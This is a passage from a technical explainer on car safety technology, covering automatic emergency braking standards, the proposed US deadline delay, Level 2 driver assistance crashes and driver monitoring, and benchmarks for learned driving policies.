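Car-to-car braking has improved faster. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder test, run at 31 to 43 mph with a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. In its stationary-car test at 43 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024.

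NHTSA ran its own track tests while writing the US standard. None of the vehicles in its 2020 research met every requirement for both cars and pedestrians. Among 2023 models, one vehicle, which cost less than the average new car, avoided a lead vehicle at every speed and in every scenario, though not in every run at the hardest setting. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

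### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. The system must warn and brake from about 6 mph up to roughly 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. The track tests have lower top speeds, and the car must avoid contact in all of them.

| Target | Test speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 6–50 mph with no driver braking, 43–62 mph with some | Day |
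| Vehicle moving at 12 mph | 25–50 mph with no driver braking, 43–62 mph with some | Day |
| Vehicle braking at 0.3–0.5 g, 12–40 m ahead | 31 or 50 mph | Day |
| Adult walking across from the right | 6–37 mph | Day and night |
| Adult running across from the left | 6–37 mph | Day |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 6–34 mph | Day and night |
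| Adult walking ahead of the car | 6–40 mph | Day and night |

The test with a braking lead vehicle is especially demanding at the shortest distance. If both vehicles are traveling at 50 mph, 12 m apart, when the front one brakes at 0.5 g, a car that starts braking one second later must decelerate at about 6 m/s² to avoid contact. If it waits another half second, it must decelerate at about 9 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tires on a dry road.

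Besides the steel-plate test, the standard tests for false braking by having the car drive between two parked cars. The car must warn the driver when it detects a fault or a blocked sensor that would prevent the system from meeting the standard. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The standard replaces a much weaker voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA said in its 2024 rule that the "vast majority" of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph.

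### Rules and ratings in Europe

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, is less demanding than the US standard. It covers speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), allows some impact at the upper end of that range and tests pedestrian braking in daylight. It also allows failure in up to 10% of test runs, whereas a vehicle fails the US test if it makes any contact. But the European rules took effect much earlier, and car-to-car braking has been compulsory on all new cars since July 2024.

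Euro NCAP, a consumer rating program, has tougher tests, which include pedestrians at night, cyclists, motorcyclists and turns at junctions. It awards points for slowing as well as for stopping. A carmaker can still sell a car that scores badly. NHTSA runs a similar rating program in the US and planned to add pedestrian braking for model year 2026, but postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

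### The proposed delay

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency cited the preliminary tests of 2025 models but gave no pass rates. The current deadlines stand unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

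Carmakers had opposed parts of the standard from the start. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in 2024 that one vehicle passing some of the time did not show that the whole industry could comply. Petitioners also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph and to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests. The group's president, John Bozzella, predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

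The objection to single runs is partly justified. A car that avoids the target 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of getting through 50 independent runs without contact, so carmakers must build in a large margin. But the alternative they suggested is lenient, because a car that hits the target in one run out of ten would pass a five-out-of-seven test 97% of the time.

Safety groups want the original date kept. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers had more than five years to prepare and 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless vehicles, which rely on automatic braking, while delaying a braking standard for ordinary cars.

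The 90% figure is weak support for the original date, because a car's AEB can meet the 2016 pledge and still fall far short of the standard. The rapid gains in IIHS's test are better evidence, but they were measured at 43 mph with a stationary car as the target, not at 62 mph or with a pedestrian in the dark.

If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 720 more deaths. The true number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems anyway, or if many could not have met the 2029 date. It would also be lower if rushed systems often braked needlessly, so the missing data on false alarms matter to the decision.

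## Driver assistance that relies on a human to intervene

Unlike automatic emergency braking, Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed for miles at a time, while the driver supervises and takes over when it fails. Most systems combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind other traffic, with software that keeps the car centered in its lane. Ford's BlueCruise works this way and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets.

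### From error to takeover

A takeover starts when the system makes an error or meets conditions it cannot handle. Sometimes the software detects the problem and hands back control, as BlueCruise can when the markings it needs on both sides of the lane are no longer visible. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening, and steer or brake.

Takeovers are harder when the software does not detect its own error. If the detector misses a stopped truck, the car keeps its speed and gives no warning, so the driver has to notice both the truck and that the car isn't slowing down. Even a driver who sees the truck may lose time waiting for the car to brake.

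NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens on how quickly drivers respond after looking away. Participants drove manually and sometimes looked at something inside the car. Occasionally, as they looked up, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from a collision. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often.

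These participants were already in control of the car. A driver who has been supervising may also have to find the wheel and pedals and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, so 2 seconds is probably optimistic for a distracted supervisor.

The table applies these times to a car traveling at 70 mph that brakes at 7 m/s². The last column shows how long before impact the hazard must be in view for the car to stop in time.

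| Driver's behavior | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds after a short glance away | 1.5 s | 117 m | 3.7 s |
| Responds after a longer glance away | 2 s | 133 m | 4.2 s |
| Looks away until an alert at 3 s, then takes 2 s | 5 s | 226 m | 7.2 s |
| Looks away until an alert at 5 s, then takes 2 s | 7 s | 289 m | 9.2 s |

NTSB calculated how long drivers had a clear line of sight at two places where Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stopped cars in 2024. On a straight stretch of highway in San Antonio, the driver had about 12 seconds at 75 mph. On a curve in Philadelphia, the driver had about 5 seconds at 71 mph, and another car may have shortened that. At the posted 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly 8 seconds. Five seconds is just enough for a driver who is watching the road.

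### Monitoring the driver

The older way to check on a driver is to measure steering torque, the twisting force that a hand applies to the wheel. This shows whether someone is holding the wheel, but not where they are looking. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without torque, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 m. Some drivers have attached weights to the wheel to imitate a hand, and IIHS now includes this trick in its tests. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash with partial automation that NTSB investigated, Tesla's Autopilot detected torque for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on.

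Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the eyes and head and assigns it to a zone, such as the windshield or the center screen. The BlueCruise version in the two Fords gave its first alert after 5 seconds of continuous looking away. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts became more urgent, and the car eventually slowed to about 6 mph or stopped. But a 0.2-second look at the windshield reset the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road 4% of the time.

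Euro NCAP's criteria for its top ratings are stricter. The car must warn the driver after they look away for 3 seconds, and also when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. EU law requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026, while the US has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

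Even a camera that accurately measures where a driver is looking can miss inattention, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

### Attention as automation improves

Drivers have less to do, and are less involved, when a system rarely fails than when they have to correct it every few minutes. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated tasks, or looked away for longer, with Level 2 assistance than when driving manually. In one of them, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more of these tasks with a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer stretches, than with its earlier one.

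People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, people who watched very short driving clips missed 57% of sudden hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Supervising a car is a different task, but highway drivers also rarely see a stopped vehicle in their lane.

In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their system as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things while the system was on. Some designs try to keep drivers involved by letting them adjust the steering without switching the system off. This improves engagement but makes lane centering less precise, and it only works while the driver's hands are on the wheel.

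Lower driver attention could cancel out any safety benefit of continuous steering. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar vehicles that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no reduction in crash rates. The newest vehicles were from model year 2019, so the result may not apply to current systems.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog and dust can blind them. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect degraded camera images and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether FSD responds properly in these conditions.

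By March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that visibility was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

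Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

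On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. FOX 13 Seattle reported in *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* that NHTSA was also checking six other crashes for a possible link.

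In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognize poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and requested any research on drivers' reaction times. Two questions concern Tesla's earlier decisions. One is about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The other is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

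The letter also lists 15 public statements and asks whether they overstate what FSD can do. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website says in smaller print that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. The letter asks whether Tesla intends to issue a recall, since the investigation had not yet led to one. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026.

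NHTSA closed its investigation of phantom braking in Teslas on the same day, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

### Ford BlueCruise and stopped vehicles

The San Antonio crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, when a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. In the last 5 seconds before impact, the Ford's driver looked at the center screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station. The monitoring software alerted him twice between 30 and 5 seconds before impact, but rated him attentive in the last 5 seconds because each look at the road reset its timer. NTSB estimates that he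 looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Two people died, one of whom was standing beside the Elantra. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. An image from the driver-facing camera, taken 2 seconds before the crash, shows an object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The software recorded her as looking at the road. When investigators put a phone in the same position in another Mach-E, the software classified a person looking at it as looking through the windshield every time.

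Neither car braked. The Philadelphia car recorded what its combined camera and radar data showed in the last 2 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead | Detection confidence, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to respond.

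The car did not detect that its sensing was inadequate. Its checks for problems such as a blocked camera showed normal values, and BlueCruise gave no warning. The equivalent data from San Antonio are missing because the module that should have recorded them did not.

Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at highway speed. To limit false alarms, Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. It said its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cutoff, and hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph. A check for fog or dirt could not have detected the cutoff, but Ford knew about it in advance and could have capped the speed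 of hands-free mode or told drivers.

NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways and with monitoring drivers' eyes as well as steering torque. In March 2026 it recommended that Ford make the monitoring stricter, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and limit speeding. NTSB's recommendations are not binding, but NHTSA can order a recall, and its defects office has opened its own BlueCruise investigation, according to WardsAuto. The Philadelphia driver was charged with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported in March that no trial date had been set.

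### What crash reports can and cannot show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include any crash in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle is towed. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

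These figures do not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from that data. Ford's data programs were not designed to identify such crashes. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla's count may also be incomplete, since the company told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

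The reports also lack mileage, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly miles in each driving mode. Even with those figures, a fair comparison would have to account for road type, because drivers use these systems heavily on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A crash database also leaves out failures that drivers corrected in time, so it cannot show how often the system fails.

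A report that driver assistance was "engaged" does not show that it caused the crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

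Outsiders often cannot check such details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. The EU requires new cars to record whether their safety systems were active before a crash. The US has no such requirement for driver assistance, and NHTSA dropped its plan to begin work on one in 2025.

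## Driving policies learned from examples and from trial and error

The last step in automatic emergency braking is often a simple rule, such as a threshold on time to collision. A driving policy replaces that rule, and sometimes every step before it, with a learned function that maps what the vehicle senses to a path or control commands. Engineers train policies on recordings of people driving (imitation learning) or by trial and error, usually in a simulator (reinforcement learning). Many recent systems combine the two.

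### Learning from recorded driving

Each training example pairs a state s, meaning what a car sensed at one moment, with the action a that its driver took next. The action may be a steering angle and brake pressure, or the path the car followed over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the average squared gap between its choices and the driver's:

L = (1/N) · Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

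Drivers label this data as they drive, so a company with many cars on the road can collect it far more cheaply than hand-drawn bounding boxes.

The loss measures errors only in situations that human drivers reached. Suppose a policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts 50 cm toward the curb. Good drivers rarely let that happen, so few examples show how to steer back. The policy is then more likely to make another error, and the car moves further from anything in the data, a distribution shift that the policy itself causes.

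A bound on the damage appears in work by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. T is the number of decisions on a trip, and J is the total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then:

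J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

An error at one step can make all the later steps bad. If each step has a probability ε of starting such a run, the expected number of bad steps over a trip of T steps is about εT²/2, which is within the bound of εT². At ten decisions a second and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 bad steps for a 10-second trip and 360 for a one-minute trip. If errors did not spread, the expected totals would be 0.1 and 0.6. Some problems reach this worst case, but a car that drifts a little on a wide road usually stays in situations the policy has learned to handle.

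Collecting corrections brings the growth down. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the policy drives, an expert records what they would have done in each state it reached, and engineers add these examples to the data and retrain. After enough rounds, the bound becomes:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT + a constant

Here ε measures errors in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. In lane keeping u is small, because a good driver recovers from a drift within a second or two. In an emergency it is large. A car at 45 mph that brakes half a second late travels 10 m further before it starts to slow, and no expert can recover that distance. If u grows in proportion to T, the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also takes a lot of labor, since someone has to judge every new state, and letting a half-trained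 policy drive on a public road is dangerous. Ross and colleagues tested their steering policy in a kart-racing video game.

### Misleading cues

A policy can match recordings closely by relying on something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it, most commonly the driver's previous action. Suppose a driver brakes for a hazard once in every 1,000 frames. A policy that repeats the previous action differs from the driver only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it ends, so it matches 99.8% of the recording. When the policy drives the vehicle, the previous action is its own, so it never starts to brake.

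*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is one form of the causal misidentification described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In a related failure, the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and may fail to pull away when the light turns green. Researchers have tried fixes such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one such problem works on another.

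Zhou, Shi and Li tested for copying in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) by keeping the first second of real Waymo recordings and changing the destination. A car that had gone straight in the recording might now have to turn left. Their imitation planner reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes. It reached the changed goals in 31% of scenes, even though the researchers always chose whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the goal.

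### End-to-end networks and language models

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a path, and engineers train all its parts to improve that path. Tesla described the city-street part of Full Self-Driving as a single end-to-end network when it released version 12 in 2024. DrivoR, a camera-based research planner from 2026, compresses the images from one moment into 64 blocks of numbers. One part of the network then proposes candidate paths, and another scores each path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The car follows the highest-scoring path.

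A vision-language-action (VLA) model includes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and images. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "turn right at the next junction", and can produce a written description of the scene as well as a path. Examples published in 2025 include SimLingo (one front camera), ORION (six cameras), AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1. *BLUE* (2026) aims to use language more efficiently.

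Supporters hope that general knowledge will help with situations too rare to appear in driving data, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, also discuss using written reasoning to check that a decision fits the traffic rules. But a written explanation may not match what determined the path. Writing it also takes time, which lengthens the stopping distance.

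General-purpose models can now drive a real car at low speed. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) gave four of them camera frames from a Toyota Corolla and direct control of its steering and speed on a parking-lot course marked with cones. The car could keep moving while a model was computing its next command. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each, and none got past halfway.

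### Trial and error with a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded driver. At each step the policy observes a state, chooses an action such as an acceleration and a turning rate, and receives a reward r. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash two seconds away counts for 82% of its full penalty. Learning the penalty for a crash requires crashing many times, so training takes place in simulation.

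The reward that Zhou and colleagues used has five parts:

| Part | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0 if the nearest vehicle is at least 1 m away, falling to −1 at contact |
| Road edge | 0 if the car is at least 1 m inside the edge, falling to −2 at 1 m beyond it |
| Progress | Meters gained toward the goal minus 0.1, limited to between −2 and 1 |
| Smoothness | −0.5 for an abrupt change in acceleration or turning |
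| Completion | 10 on reaching the goal |

The size of each reward term matters as much as the choice of terms. With equal weights and no discounting, a car waiting behind an obstacle loses 0.1 per step, so waiting 10 seconds loses as much reward as touching another vehicle for one second. A policy that maximizes total reward may therefore learn to scrape past the obstacle instead of waiting.

Zhou and colleagues trained one policy by reinforcement learning alone and another that also received features from the imitation planner. On the scenes with changed goals, the results were:

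| Training | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31% | 16% | 9% | 45% |
| Reinforcement | 4% | 33% | 56% | 7% |
| Both | 50% | 22% | 27% | 1% |

Combining the methods got more cars to their goals but also caused more collisions, because many cars that would have been stuck now moved and hit something. Raising the weights on collisions and road edges from 1 to 5 did not reduce collisions, which rose from 23% to 27%. Part of the collision rate comes from the simulator. When the researchers replayed the human driver's path among simulated traffic on the original scenes, 18% of the replays ended in a collision.

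### A racing policy that dodges cars

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a racetrack and tested it at an intersection. They reasoned that overtaking in a race and avoiding a crash both require split-second maneuvers near the limit of tire grip.

The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes in 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view ahead and outputs a throttle setting and a steering angle. It has no brake command, so the car can slow down only by easing off the throttle. In the simulator, the car shared the track with 15 cars driven by an earlier racing policy. In one version of the training it overtook cars going the same way, and in the other it drove against the traffic and had to avoid oncoming cars.

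The reward was 5 × throttle² at each step, with a penalty of 2 for jerking the steering from one extreme to the other, which worked in the simulator but would make a real car weave. Unlike the reward in the previous table, it had no collision penalty, and a crash only ended the run. At full throttle and γ = 0.99, the discounted future reward approaches 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so a policy could lose up to 500 points by crashing. The researchers chose this design because explicit penalties tend to make a policy avoid obstacles by too wide a margin.

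Each version trained for 100 million steps. The researchers picked the best saved copy, which came from 40 million steps for same-direction traffic and 60 million for oncoming traffic. They ran it without further training on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar. Another small car approached at 1 m/s, ten times each from the right, head-on and from the left. The comparison method was model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next few moves from equations of the car's motion. The table shows how often each method avoided a collision.

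| Method | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Policy trained with same-direction traffic | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Policy trained against oncoming traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Each cell covers ten runs, so each 10-point lead in the side tests is a single run. The head-on gap between the two policies, six runs against three, is also weak evidence. If the policies were equally good, the second would lead by at least that much by chance nearly one time in five. Both learned policies did at least as well as model predictive control in every test, which is the stronger result.

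Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the weak head-on result of model predictive control to computing time, which was 13.2 milliseconds per decision against 0.2 for the network. But at the test speed of 1 m/s, a car moves only 1.3 cm in 13 milliseconds, so the simplified equations they used to keep the controller fast probably mattered more. At 70 mph the same delay would add 41 cm. The test speed was also probably too low to bring the tires near their limit of grip, so the results are little evidence of the skill that racing was meant to teach. The policy could also swerve into a car alongside, because it sees only what lies ahead. Even the better version crashed in four of ten head-on runs. The study shows that simulator training can transfer to hardware, but the system is not ready for the road.

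Other researchers build the safety limit into training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a car can still avoid a crash.

### Scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Most published policies report results on one of two benchmarks. NAVSIM uses real recordings, with 12,146 test scenes according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). The policy sees one moment and plans a four-second path. Software then checks that path against other road users, who in the first version follow their recorded movements regardless. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score for each scene as:

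score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

NC falls to zero if the car has an at-fault collision, and DAC falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the time to collision stays above a limit, and C measures comfort. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8 out of 100.

Bench2Drive tests driving policies in closed loop on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, some of which require emergency braking. The success rate is the share of routes that the policy completes without a violation. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finished every route but hit one pedestrian on each would therefore score 50, more than UniAD, a well-known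 end-to-end network from 2023.

The table combines figures collected by Wang, Jiang and colleagues in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) and by Löwens, Funke and Condurache in *Driving on Memory* (2026). Both groups work at Bosch.

| System | Year | NAVSIM score (first version) | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 2023 | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
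| SimLingo (VLA) | 2025 | Not reported | 85.9 | 66.8% |
| AutoVLA (VLA) | 2025 | 89.1 | 78.8 | 57.7% |
| DriveSuprim | 2025 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SafeDrive | 2026 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 2026 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DrivoR | 2026 | 93.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |

Closed-loop driving scores have nearly doubled in three years, though the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The best system in the table still fails on three in ten routes, and some of those failures are timeouts or missed signs rather than crashes.

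### Why matching recorded driving proves little

Older tests score a policy by the distance between its planned path and the one the human drove. Suppose a driver at 15 m/s starts braking at 7 m/s² when a pedestrian is 17 m ahead, and stops with 0.9 m to spare. A policy that brakes 0.2 seconds later travels 3 m further and hits the pedestrian at 12 mph. A policy that brakes 0.3 seconds earlier stops 4.5 m short of where the driver did. The policy that hits the pedestrian gets the better score because its planned path is closer to the driver's.

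Across seven systems, Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between distance from the recorded path and the Bench2Drive driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). UniAD stayed closest to the recorded path, with an error of 0.73 m, but had the second-lowest driving score.

NAVSIM's score does much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The correlation for its collision component is only 0.45, partly because all eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think that its caution, which NAVSIM rewards, makes it drive too slowly and incur penalties in closed-loop tests.

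Löwens and colleagues built a version of DrivoR without cameras. It receives stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, along with the car's current speed and acceleration, so it has information about the road layout but none about current traffic. On NAVSIM it scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive its driving score fell from 61.0 to 34.7 and its success rate from 30.5% to 9.5%.

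A policy that cannot see traffic can do so well because the recorded car has often already started braking when the test begins. The policy receives the car's deceleration as an input, so it only has to continue the maneuver for four seconds. Löwens and colleagues also found that this policy drives more slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoids many conflicts over so short a time. Every Bench2Drive route starts from a standstill, so the policy has no initial braking to continue.

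Recordings also contain few emergencies, so other researchers add them. For *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) rebuilt real scenes as a photorealistic simulation and added a vehicle on course to collide in about four seconds. On the original recordings, the planned paths of UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end network, overlapped with another road user at most 0.2% of the time. In the edited scenes, the simulated car crashed in 89% of runs when it followed UniAD's raw plans and in 93% when it followed VAD's. Detection was mostly not at fault, because at 5 to 25 m the networks' own detection outputs included the dangerous vehicle in over 80% of cases in nearly every kind of scene.

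Newer systems still do worse when researchers insert a hazard. Löwens and colleagues ran DrivoR in RealEngine, another photorealistic simulator, where it scored 88.2 on ordinary scenes and 53.8 on 21 tests with added road users.

Recorded driving is useful for some comparisons. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the network with the largest path error on a varied set of real scenes also drove worst in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which errors on recordings and closed-loop failures fell together as engineers scaled up a single design, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. A company can therefore use recordings to compare two versions of its own policy, but recordings are poor evidence that the policy will brake for a child. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one with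 reactive traffic.

### Unfamiliar obstacles

Even closed-loop scores can overstate how well a policy drives if it trained on the same kinds of situation. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran seven learned policies on 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar object in the lane. The average success rate fell by 22.8% on the changed routes. SimLingo fell from 79% to 55%, and TransFuser++, which uses lidar as well as a camera, fell from 79% to 61%.

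The four best policies performed most reliably when the new object was out of their way and they only had to drive on. Their combined score fell by 7% when they had to slow down for something that looked different, and by 54% on routes that called for an unfamiliar response, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. All four went from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a street, stood across the road. TransFuser++ hit obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. SimLingo collided with people walking along the lane in 87% of runs, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

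PlanT 2.0, another of the seven, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. It steered around roadworks perfectly when traffic cones were present. After the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, it failed every time. Better detection could not have helped, because the policy had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to any obstruction in its lane.

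CARLA's graphics are crude and the policies were trained on limited data, so commercial systems may not show drops of the same size. The wall is also an extreme case, but collision avoidance has to handle objects that nobody anticipated.

### One network or separate modules

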